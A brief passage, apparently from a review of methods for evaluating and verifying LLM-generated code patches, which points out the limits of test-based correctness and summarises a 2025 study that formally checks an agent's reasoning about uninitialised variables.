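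"Correct" here also means only that the patch passes the benchmark's tests, which accept some wrong patches. The model had access to those tests and the developers' fix, neither of which exists for a new issue. The method might replace test runs during training, but it inherits the gaps in the tests. The execution-free scorers in the CodeT section can similarly replace test runs when choosing among patches.

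*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) translates an agent's reasoning steps into formal statements and checks them. The check validated the agent's reasoning in 13 of 20 cases involving variables that a program might use before giving them a value.
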